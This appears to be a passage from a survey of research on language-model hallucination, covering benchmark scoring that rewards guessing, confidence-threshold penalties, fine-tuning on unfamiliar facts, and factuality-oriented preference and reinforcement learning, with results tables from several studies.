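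The same paper proves that both goals become achievable when the learner also sees examples labelled as invalid. This gives some theoretical support to post-training, which can supply such labels. But a rejected answer in a preference dataset is only one that somebody liked less than another, and it may well be true. The results also concern what a learner achieves with unlimited data, so they do not predict how much coverage a particular assistant must lose to make fewer errors.

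### Why accuracy tests favour guessing

Post-training could reduce the guessing that arises in pretraining by teaching models to abstain, but it often doesn't. Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know", so any answer with a chance of being right, however small, has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers would, on average, score about three points and make about 997 false statements, while a model that says "I don't know" each time would score zero.

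To see how common this scoring is, they checked ten benchmarks from four prominent sources: two leaderboards that combine several tests, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6 points, and a reply that does not help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, so a reply with invented facts may still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

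Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this does not measure hallucination. A model that invented every answer and gave each one 0% confidence would have zero calibration error.

The survey is good evidence about the best-known tests, but it covers only ten benchmarks, and six of them test mathematics, programming, reasoning or instruction following, where abstaining has little to do with inventing facts such as birthdays. Its evidence about training is indirect. Companies choose between models partly by such scores, and reinforcement learning with an answer key can apply the same scoring directly, but the 2025 paper has no experiment showing that changing a leaderboard changes how often a model guesses.

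Accuracy can be misleading. On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but makes almost three times as many errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument published in *Nature*. They asked the questions once with no scoring rule and once with an instruction that only correct answers count, so the model should make its best guess.

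| SimpleQA run | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI website, 2025 | GPT-5 mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| *Nature*, no rule stated | GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| *Nature*, told to guess | GPT-5 mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the 2025 figures, a penalty of just 0.05 points per error would put GPT-5 mini ahead of o4-mini. In the *Nature* run with no stated rule, GPT-5 mini gave false answers to 25% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, while o4-mini gave false answers to 97% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

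The last two rows matter most for whether post-training removes the tendency to fabricate. After a single instruction that favoured guessing, GPT-5 mini guessed almost every time and was wrong about as often as o4-mini. Its earlier low error rate had come from abstaining. The comparison does not show what made the two models different.

### A penalty stated in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose to tell the model how costly an error is. Each question comes with a confidence threshold t, and the scoring is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for an error. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

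p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

If a model is one-third confident in an answer and t is 0.75, an error loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (This penalty is misprinted as 2 in the 2025 paper and corrected in the *Nature* version.) Answering has an expected score of 1/3 − (2/3 × 3), or about −1.67, so the model should abstain. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the same guess has an expected score of about +0.33. If t is 0.25, an error loses only a third of a point and the expected score is about +0.11, so the model should guess.

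Penalising wrong answers is an old idea. Some school examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long deducted marks for them, and in 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow analysed when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge these precedents but claim two additions. They want each question to state the penalty so that a model can adjust to it, and they want the main benchmarks to use this scoring because separate hallucination tests rarely influence leaderboards.

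In the *Nature* paper they tested how scoring would affect a developer's decision to adopt a simple safeguard. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice, judges whether its two answers are consistent, and abstains if they are not. These are the results without a stated rule, with the error rates worked out from the published scores:

| Model | Accuracy, before → after safeguard | Errors, before → after safeguard |
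|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, although it removed a third of Claude Opus 4.5's errors and about two thirds of the other three models'. Under a penalty of one point per error, every model scored better with the safeguard, whether or not the question mentioned the penalty.

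When the question stated that errors carried no penalty, the safeguard no longer reduced accuracy. This result is less impressive because the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers in that condition and never abstain. The experiment still supports the narrower claim that accuracy scores discourage developers from adopting a method that works.

### Whether models act on the penalty

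A model can use the scoring rule to decide when to abstain only if it can estimate its own chance of being right, and a better rule does not supply that estimate. Kalai and colleagues reply that judging one's confidence takes much less computation than being accurate. A small model that has learned no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, whereas one that has learned a little has to judge how confident to be. Most fabrication probably happens in the second case, where the model has some related knowledge, so the example answers only part of the objection.

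Tests of existing models are mostly discouraging. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer on questions ranging from school arithmetic to Humanity's Last Exam. The models answered almost every question, even when the penalty was high enough that they should have abstained on most. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), summarizing this work, reports that scores improved when the researchers collected each model's stated confidence and applied the threshold afterwards. This means the models' stated confidence contained useful information that they did not use when deciding whether to answer.

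The four models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a better result. The researchers first measured a model's confidence on each question, then told it to abstain when its confidence was below a stated level, which they varied. Abstention followed both the measured confidence and the stated level. The result may be better because this instruction gives the threshold, whereas a model that sees only a penalty has to work it out. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites two studies in which wording mattered. In one, an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. In the other, an explicit "I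 don't know" instruction made the coverage of Llama 3 8B collapse.

These tests do not refute Kalai and colleagues, because their proposal is about what developers would build if the main scores changed, and the tested models came from companies that still compete on accuracy. Whether training can teach the skill is a separate question, and a single fixed penalty is unlikely to be enough. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that such a penalty gives a model only one balance between accuracy and coverage, so a developer who needs a different balance has to retrain the model or pick another.

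The *Nature* paper acknowledges that people seldom attach a confidence threshold to their questions in ordinary use. A model could therefore learn to obey stated penalties on tests and still guess when nobody states one. The right threshold also depends on the subject, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about the weight limit of a lift. The three outcomes of correct, wrong and "I don't know" also fit long answers poorly. The theorems count a biography as a single error whether it has one false detail or twenty, and they give no separate credit for leaving out a doubtful date or marking it as uncertain.

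## Experiments on supervised fine-tuning with unfamiliar facts

Models may guess because of how tests are scored or because of the example answers in SFT. In an April 2023 lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, John Schulman argued that SFT can itself teach a model to fabricate. Schulman had cofounded OpenAI and, according to Local News Matters, led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT.

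The Decoder, a technology news site, explains the argument with a training question about the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, a Star Wars character. The example answer, "Solo", is correct. It teaches a base model that already knows the film to state something it knows, but it teaches a model that has never come across the film to give a title anyway. Conversely, an example answer of "I don't know" teaches a model that could have answered the question to withhold information.

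People who write example answers usually can't tell what the model being trained knows, and Schulman thought the problem remained when another model writes the answers. Leo Gao had already argued more generally, in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021), that a model becomes overconfident if it imitates someone who knows more than it does, and underconfident if it imitates someone who knows less.

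To test the hypothesis, researchers first quiz the base model to find out which training facts are new to it. They then vary how many unfamiliar facts they train it on.

### How new facts affect old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, on short questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They asked each question ten times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and each time collected the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They classed 24% of the facts as "highly known" because the most probable answer was right every time, 23% as "maybe known" because it was right only sometimes, and 17% as "weakly known"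 because only sampled answers were ever right.

They then trained copies of the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, the unknown facts did almost no harm, and leaving them out made little difference. After 50 passes the model had learned everything in the set and its accuracy was lower, especially if many of the facts had been unknown. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results:

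accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k and u are the numbers of known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far, each divided by the size of the training set. If half of the set is unknown, learning all of that half costs about 4 points. The measured drop for such a set was similar, from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

Fine-tuning on unknown facts made the model less accurate even on facts it had known well. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on seven kinds of question that were absent from the training set. This effect was smaller but still clear, with a coefficient of −3.0, compared with −8.3 for the kinds of question the model had trained on.

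Gekhman and colleagues interpret this spread to unrelated questions as a sign that the model learns a general habit of giving answers it has no basis for, as Schulman had suggested. But their models answered every question in these runs, so the results could not show whether fine-tuning made them more likely to guess rather than decline to answer. A wrong answer also doesn't show whether a model has forgotten a fact or stopped using what it knows.

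One further experiment did allow abstention, by replacing the answers to the unknown half of a training set with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, while wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. Training for 50 passes no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered. This result fits Schulman's explanation and forgetting equally well, because the new labels neither teach guessing nor contain new facts that could displace old ones.

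A developer could also delete the unknown facts from the fine-tuning data. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took such findings into account for Llama 3 and kept its SFT examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining. But deleting too much can reduce accuracy. Training on highly known facts alone gave 40.5% accuracy at the early stopping point, while training on maybe-known facts gave 43.6%, apparently because practice on facts a model recalls unreliably helps it recall other such facts.

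All of this comes from one model and from answers a few words long.

### What a model says when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested what a model does with questions it cannot answer, which is closer to Schulman's hypothesis. They start from the training loss. When a base model has no useful knowledge about a group of training questions, it can still reduce its loss on them by making the same "blind guess" every time:

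P_unf = the distribution P that minimises the total loss over the unfamiliar examples.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model that can't tell the unfamiliar questions apart does best by matching the overall mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples. If 30% of those examples have the answer "Paris", it should give "Paris" a probability of 30% each time. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on the same mix when later asked other unfamiliar questions.

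One experiment fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. In one training set, the correct letters were evenly spread. In another, they were evenly spread for familiar questions but always B or C for unfamiliar ones. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved toward an equal chance for each letter, and the second moved toward half B and half C. The letters have nothing to do with what the questions are about, so the second model must have learned its preference for B and C from the unfamiliar training examples.

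They also trained three models on TriviaQA, varying only the answers in the training examples. The model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions increasingly abstained instead. For the third model, the researchers assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to questions at random, and it abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. "I don't know" examples therefore help only if they are paired with questions that are unfamiliar to the model being trained. A developer who copies them from another model's training data may end up with pairings that are effectively random.

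In the version published in 2025, Kang and colleagues found the same pattern on TriviaQA with Mistral 7B and also applied the idea to reward models, training them to give unfamiliar claims low scores. They acknowledge that their account best describes wholly unfamiliar questions. Many real questions are partly familiar, and a model may answer these by combining something it knows with a guess.

### Forgetting as a separate cause

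*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, April 2026) again examined how fine-tuning on new facts damages a model's knowledge of old ones. The team trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it did not know. The facts were of four kinds, including the country a place is in and the language of a work. The team tested the model on other facts it knew well, which they had left out of training.

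In the first one or two passes over the training data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it then learned the unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 15 points. Accuracy did not fall when the researchers left out the unknown facts, so those facts, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the drop.

They then tried to teach the new facts without the damage, using a method called self-distillation. They train the model for one pass on known facts only, so that it learns the format, and freeze a copy of it as the "teacher". Training then continues on all the facts with an extra penalty:

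loss = next-token loss + λ · KL(teacher ‖ student).

The student is the model being trained, and λ sets the strength of the KL penalty. As in RLHF, the penalty grows as the student drifts away from the frozen model. The next-token loss still trains the student to learn a new answer, while the penalty limits unnecessary changes to its other probabilities.

With this penalty, accuracy on the held-out facts ended only about 2 points below its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts:

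| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, after training | New facts answered correctly | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | not in training | 95.8% |
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |

The last two rows give the results when the researchers updated only some of the model's parameters. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, and earlier research links them to the storage of facts. When the researchers trained only the attention layers, the model learned the format and kept its old facts but learned almost none of the new ones. This is useful to a developer who wants to change how a model responds without adding knowledge. On two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, training all the attention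 parameters did not prevent forgetting, and the researchers had to restrict training to one part of the attention layers. Self-distillation worked on both models, leaving accuracy on the held-out facts 2 to 3 points below that of a model trained only on known facts, compared with 11 to 12 points for ordinary SFT.

The small model's accuracy fell more on maybe-known facts than on better-known ones, from about 64% to 43% under ordinary SFT and to 58% with self-distillation. On weakly known facts, its accuracy was about 15% to 17% before training and about 14% after ordinary SFT, but only 4% or 5% after training on well-known facts alone. The 2024 study also found a drawback to training only on what a model knows best.

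Kaplan and colleagues also tried the two remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies that contains facts only incidentally. They tested the model on 229 facts it had known well. For 200 instructions, they also had another model compare its replies with reference replies.

| Qwen 2.5 1.5B on Alpaca | Known facts answered correctly at the end | Preferred replies |
|---|---|---|
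| Before training | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary SFT | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

The paper reports that ordinary SFT lost 7.4 points from a peak of 86.9% after three passes. Compared with the model before training, the loss was only 2.6 points, or about six of the 229 questions. Stopping after three passes would have kept more facts than either remedy did by the end of training. The Alpaca test therefore suggests that the remedies also help with ordinary instruction data, but it is too small to show how much.

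To find the cause of the forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had plausible names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million plausible names reduced its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million random identifiers reduced it by about 4.

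Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with old facts about similar-looking things. When they made the names gradually less like real ones, the damage from 10,000 facts fell from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and 2.1. Two other explanations fit the results less well. Realistic names and identifiers should have done similar damage if the model had learned to answer regardless of its knowledge, and a million identifiers should have displaced many old facts if it had run out of room.

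They explain the interference with a simplified model of memory. Each subject has an internal representation k, a list of numbers, and each answer has a direction u. Learning that a new subject has the answer a changes the score of any answer y for an old subject by

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩.

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average of the answer directions weighted by the model's current probabilities, and the angle brackets denote a measure of how closely two lists of numbers align. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, it also moves a little toward placing Milan in Greece, because it represents the two names similarly. An identifier overlaps less with Milan, so training on it changes the model's answer about Milan less.

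In the simplified model, forgetting increases with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact. This matches the direction of the results better than their size. In the last layer of the base model, the average overlap with real cities was 0.71 for plausible names and 0.45 for identifiers. A million identifiers should therefore cause more forgetting than 10,000 plausible names, since 1,000,000 × 0.45² is about 200,000 and 10,000 × 0.71² is about 5,000. In the experiments, the identifiers caused less forgetting, 4 points compared with 10 for the plausible names. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative.

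They use "hallucination" for a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, whereas Schulman's argument was about facts the model never had, so their result does not refute it. A model trained on a million random identifiers might keep its knowledge of Milan and still assign a country to any identifier it had never seen. The experiment did not test for this. It does show that a habit of guessing is a poor explanation for lost knowledge. Kang and colleagues' evidence about unfamiliar questions still stands, and a single round of SFT could well cause both forgetting and guessing.

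### Deleting what the model cannot recall

In August 2026, Becker and colleagues applied Schulman's reasoning to realistic training data with a method called Recall Rewrite. They took 3,467 example answers from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and used GPT-5 mini to split the answers into claims. They set aside claims that require no stored knowledge, such as simple inferences from the user's question.

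For each remaining claim, GPT-5 mini wrote five questions and the base model answered each twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one. GPT-5 mini then rewrote the example answer without the unknown claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained. With Qwen 3 4B as the base model, this procedure deleted about a fifth of the 39,853 claims that require knowledge and turned 302 answers into refusals.

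Recall Rewrite deletes claims that the base model cannot recall, even if they are true. One example answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The method deleted this figure because the base model answered 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of matter and energy combined. If a base model repeats a popular myth, Recall Rewrite will tend to delete the correction for the same reason. This may be why the method hardly changed the model's TruthfulQA score, from 54.4 to 55.5.

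Becker and colleagues used the 500 biographies from their OLMo 3 comparison to test the resulting model against others trained on the same conversations. UNIT-cut, an earlier method, deletes claims to which the base model gives a low probability. FLAME replaces example answers to factual questions with the base model's own answers. The last column is calculated from the published scores and leaves out refusals, which FActScore counts as fully correct.

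| Qwen 3 4B, 500 biographies | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | FActScore | FActScore without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1% | 33.6% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4% | 32.6% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1% | 42.8% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4% | 52.4% |

Recall Rewrite raised FActScore by 42 points, but the gain is only about 19 points excluding refusals. This still overstates the improvement, because the model refused to write about the more obscure people. For the 248 people both models wrote about, the ordinary SFT model averaged 14.7 true claims and 15.6 false ones per biography, while the Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 and 8.0. The share of true claims rose from about 49% to 56%, a gain of 8 points.

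The Recall Rewrite model mostly refused requests that the ordinary model had answered badly. The ordinary model had answered 248 of the 252 refused requests, and in 224 of those biographies fewer than 40% of its claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision. It was mostly right about only one of the people in those biographies, the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

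By a rough count from these figures, Recall Rewrite removed about 7,000 false claims and 2,500 true ones. Refusals removed about 5,100 of the false claims and 1,400 of the true ones, or between three and four false claims for each true one. The shorter biographies removed fewer than two false claims for each true one. Overall, the model kept about half of the ordinary model's coverage and made less than a quarter as many false claims.

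To test the cause directly, Becker and colleagues built three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, but varied which claims the 1,777 other answers kept. When those answers kept only known claims, the model refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies. It refused 13 when half of the claims that require knowledge were unknown, and 4 when all of them were. The share of supported claims was 52% in the first case and about 39% in the other two.

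This is the best evidence so far for Schulman's hypothesis in long answers. All three models were trained on the same refusals, but only the one whose other example answers stayed within its knowledge learned to refuse often. The comparison is imperfect because those answers also contained more claims on average (16.5, compared with 13.8 and 12.6), and it covers only one base model and one set of conversations.

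The number of refusals in the training set also matters. When Becker and colleagues cut the refusals from 302 to 100 without changing the deletions, the model refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and the share of its claims that were supported fell from 56% to 44%. UNIT-cut, a simpler method, reached 45% and produced far more supported claims. Recall Rewrite's lead over UNIT-cut seems to depend more on the refusals than on a better choice of claims to delete.

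FLAME's failure in this test suggests that a model's own answers do not reliably show what it knows. A base model also fabricates, and training on its unchecked answers teaches the model to imitate those fabrications. When Becker and colleagues had the base model write longer drafts, checked them against Wikipedia and kept only the supported claims, the share of supported claims in the biographies rose to 42%.

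The Recall Rewrite model's refusals were less well targeted outside biographies. On WildHalu, it refused 55 of the 500 requests, including eight that the ordinary model had answered mostly correctly. One was about Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, and all 21 of the ordinary model's claims about it were supported. The Recall Rewrite model also refused 30 of the 541 prompts in a test of following instructions, most of which asked for things like jokes and poems. Its training data included refusals of similar requests, such as "Tell me a funny joke!" Its average score on four tests of general ability, including mathematics and programming, was still close to the ordinary model's, at 68.9 compared with 69.8.

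When the model did not refuse to answer, it still made things up. Asked about Glaceon, an ice-type Pokémon without wings, it described a flying creature with light blue wings, and 15 of its 21 checkable claims were false. The ordinary model made only four false claims in its own largely invented description. Becker and colleagues conclude that their training makes the model guess less often but does not make its guesses more reliable.

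## Experiments that reward accuracy or admitting ignorance

Recall Rewrite made a model guess less often by changing the example answers in its training data. A developer can also let the model write its own answers and reward the true ones. This reward does not depend on what raters notice, but the developer needs a reliable way to tell which answers are true and must decide how much to reward "I don't know".

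### Preferring the more accurate answer

*Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) built preference pairs without human raters. The team had a model write ten short biographies of each of 288 well-known people. GPT-3.5 split each biography into claims, and a small fact-checking model checked the claims against the person's Wikipedia page. For any two biographies of the same person, the one with the higher share of supported claims became the preferred answer. This gave up to 45 pairs per person, which the team used for DPO. They did the same with answers to questions about medical conditions.

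A second version of the scoring needs no Wikipedia page. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, Llama 1 7B answers it 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers that match the most common one. If 14 answers give a birth year of 1955 and six give 1953, the claim scores 0.7.

| Llama 2 7B, claims per answer | Biographies, true / false | Medical answers, true / false |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 13.5 / 6.5 | 10.7 / 6.2 |
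| Llama 2 Chat (ordinary RLHF) | 21.4 / 6.3 | 9.6 / 6.7 |
| DPO with the Wikipedia check | 19.3 / 2.8 | 13.3 / 3.0 |
| DPO with the model's own confidence | 11.7 / 3.5 | 12.9 / 5.3 |

With the Wikipedia check, the error rate was about half that of Llama 2 Chat. In biographies, 12.0% of claims were wrong, compared with 22.6% for Llama 2 Chat, and in medical answers 19.1% were wrong, compared with 38.1%. The reduction for biographies is 47%. The paper's abstract gives it as 53%, but that is 12.0 as a percentage of 22.6.

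The model trained with the Wikipedia check made fewer false claims and more true ones than the SFT model. The test covered people and conditions that were not in the training set, so the extra true claims must have come from knowledge the model already had. When the model was instead trained on its own confidence, it mostly said less in biographies, losing some true claims along with the false ones.

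Llama 2 Chat is a general assistant, though, and the models that beat it were trained on a single task. When Tian and colleagues applied the Wikipedia method to Llama 2 Chat, false claims per biography fell only from 6.3 to 4.4, and true claims fell from 21.4 to 20.0. Little of the gain carried over to new subjects. Training on medical answers raised the share of true claims in biographies from 77.4% to 79.6%, and training on biographies raised it in medical answers from 61.9% to 63.5%. The writing may also have suffered, since GPT-4 rated the Wikipedia-trained model more fluent than the SFT model in only 33 of 100 samples. The same kind of automatic check chose the training pairs and scored the results, so some of the measured improvement may come from errors the check misses.

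*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied a general assistant. It first gave Llama 2 70B ordinary preference training, with the SFT model judging which of its own answers better followed the instructions. The trained model beat the SFT model in 73% of comparisons, but its biographies were 22% longer and contained an average of 35.0 false claims, up from 26.8. True claims rose less, from 21.1 to 24.6. On a separate set of factual instructions, the share of true claims increased from 38.6% to 41.6%, but the number of false claims also rose. Rewarding detailed answers evidently makes a model add details whether or not it has learned them.

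To reduce false claims, the researchers added a second reward for truth alone, applied only when the instruction called for facts. A checker with access to retrieved documents scored four answers by their share of true claims, and the best and worst became an extra preference pair. Training on these pairs alone reduced false claims per biography to 23.9, but the model then won only 41% of comparisons with the ordinarily trained one. The full method used both kinds of pair, after a supervised fine-tuning stage in which the model imitated its own answers to factual questions. The resulting model gave 25.9 true and 28.5 false claims per biography and won 51% of comparisons, so it made fewer false claims than the ordinarily trained model with no measurable loss of helpfulness. The base model, given five example answers, still had a higher share of true claims (53% compared with 48%), though its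 biographies were much less informative.

Training a model to prefer more accurate answers can make it less accurate. In a pilot experiment, Lin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to prefer biographies written with retrieved documents, in which 55% of claims were true, over biographies written from memory, in which 39% were. The share of true claims in the model's own biographies then fell from 36% to 24%. When both biographies in each pair came from the model's memory, the share rose from 38% to 42%. As in the SFT experiments, rewarding facts that the model cannot recall seems to teach it to produce statements that only look like such facts.

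Looking up every claim is too slow for most reinforcement learning, so developers train a reward model to predict the result of the check. The reward model also has gaps in its knowledge, so it makes mistakes. Kang and colleagues argue that scoring a false claim too high does more harm than scoring a true claim too low, because the language model learns to make more false claims of that kind instead of just leaving out a true detail.

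They therefore built what they call a conservative reward model. An ordinary one is trained on answers written by GPT-3.5, which include true claims about subjects unfamiliar to the reward model, so it learns to often give unfamiliar claims high scores. The conservative one was trained on answers written by Llama 2 7B, the model it was based on. Subjects unfamiliar to the reward model were therefore also unfamiliar to Llama 2 7B, so most answers about them were wrong and had low scores. Answers earned 2 points for each true claim and lost 3 for each false one.

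After SFT alone, 47% of the claims in biographies were true. Reinforcement learning raised the share to 53% with the ordinary reward model and 64% with the conservative one. For plots of books and films, the shares were 45%, 54% and 80%. Both reinforcement-learning models made about the same number of true claims, so the conservative reward model helped by reducing false ones. It also made answers vaguer where the model lacked knowledge. Asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the model trained with the conservative reward gave an answer that mentioned only two elderly sisters living together in Maine, while the SFT model's answer included a town, characters and actors. The experiment used the same kind of automatic Wikipedia-based checker for training and testing, and did not test whether caution learned on biographies carried over to plots.

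### Repairing preference data

In existing preference data, the preferred answer is sometimes false. A rater may choose a fluent answer that names Sydney as the capital of Australia over one that just says "Canberra", and DPO then trains the model to make the same choice. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes F-DPO, a version of DPO with two changes.

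GPT-4o-mini first labels every answer as factual or not. If the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is factual, the method swaps them ("label flipping"). If both have the same label, the original preference stands. The second change, a margin, applies to pairs in which only the preferred answer is factual:

loss = −log σ(β(Δ − λ)).

As before, Δ measures how far training has shifted the model toward the preferred answer. Ordinary DPO has λ = 0, and F-DPO uses λ = 100, a margin that keeps pushing the answers in these pairs apart for much longer. If β is 0.1 and Δ has reached 40, ordinary DPO pushes with only 2% of its maximum force, and F-DPO with more than 99%. Huang and colleagues found that prolonged DPO made a model more confident in its errors. F-DPO prolongs training only where a truth label supports it, but nobody has measured its effect on confident errors.

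The training set had 45,000 pairs, and in 20,000 of them only the preferred answer was factual. A language model created some of the false answers by inserting two or three plausible errors into a correct answer. The "before" column gives the rates for the assistants that training started from.

| Hallucination rate | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
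| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO increased the rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO in all seven, although it left Gemma 2 2B slightly worse than before training. Both changes contributed, as the rate for Qwen2.5 14B was 3.6% with flipping alone, 3.2% with the margin alone and 0.8% with both.

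These rates are the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality, not a count of false statements. GPT-4o-mini was told not to be a harsh critic, so an otherwise sound answer with one invented date would probably pass. It had also supplied the training labels. Its scores agreed fairly well with human ratings on a sample (a correlation of 0.8), but they sometimes measured something other than truth. When the ordinary DPO model complied with a request for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, its answer scored 1 for factuality, while the F-DPO model's refusal scored 9. Some of the improvement may therefore come from refusing harmful requests.

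The improvement mostly disappeared on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied instructions outside the training data. Qwen3 8B, which had improved most, worsened from 1.7% before training to 3.0% after F-DPO, and its helpfulness score fell from 8.2 to 8.0. Four of the other six models improved, mostly by a point or less. Resistance to popular misconceptions carried over better. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5 14B's score from 50.0% to 58.5%, whereas ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. Chaduvula and colleagues did not count the claims in each answer, so it is unclear whether their models became better at telling true claims from false ones or just made fewer claims.

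### What "I don't know" is worth

A preference pair rewards abstention only if one of its two answers abstains, whereas reinforcement learning can set the value of abstention directly. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards. The binary reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The three-way reward differs only in giving 0 for "I don't know". If the model has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 under both.

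| Expected reward | Answer, 20% confident | Answer, 70% confident | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | −0.6 | +0.4 | −1 |
| Three-way | −0.6 | +0.4 | 0 |

Under the binary reward, a model does better to answer whether its chance of being right is 20% or 70%, because even a poor guess has a higher expected reward than the certain −1 for abstaining. Under the three-way reward, it does better to abstain at 20% and answer at 70%, and the two choices break even at 50%. The three-way reward is the threshold scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with the threshold fixed at one half.

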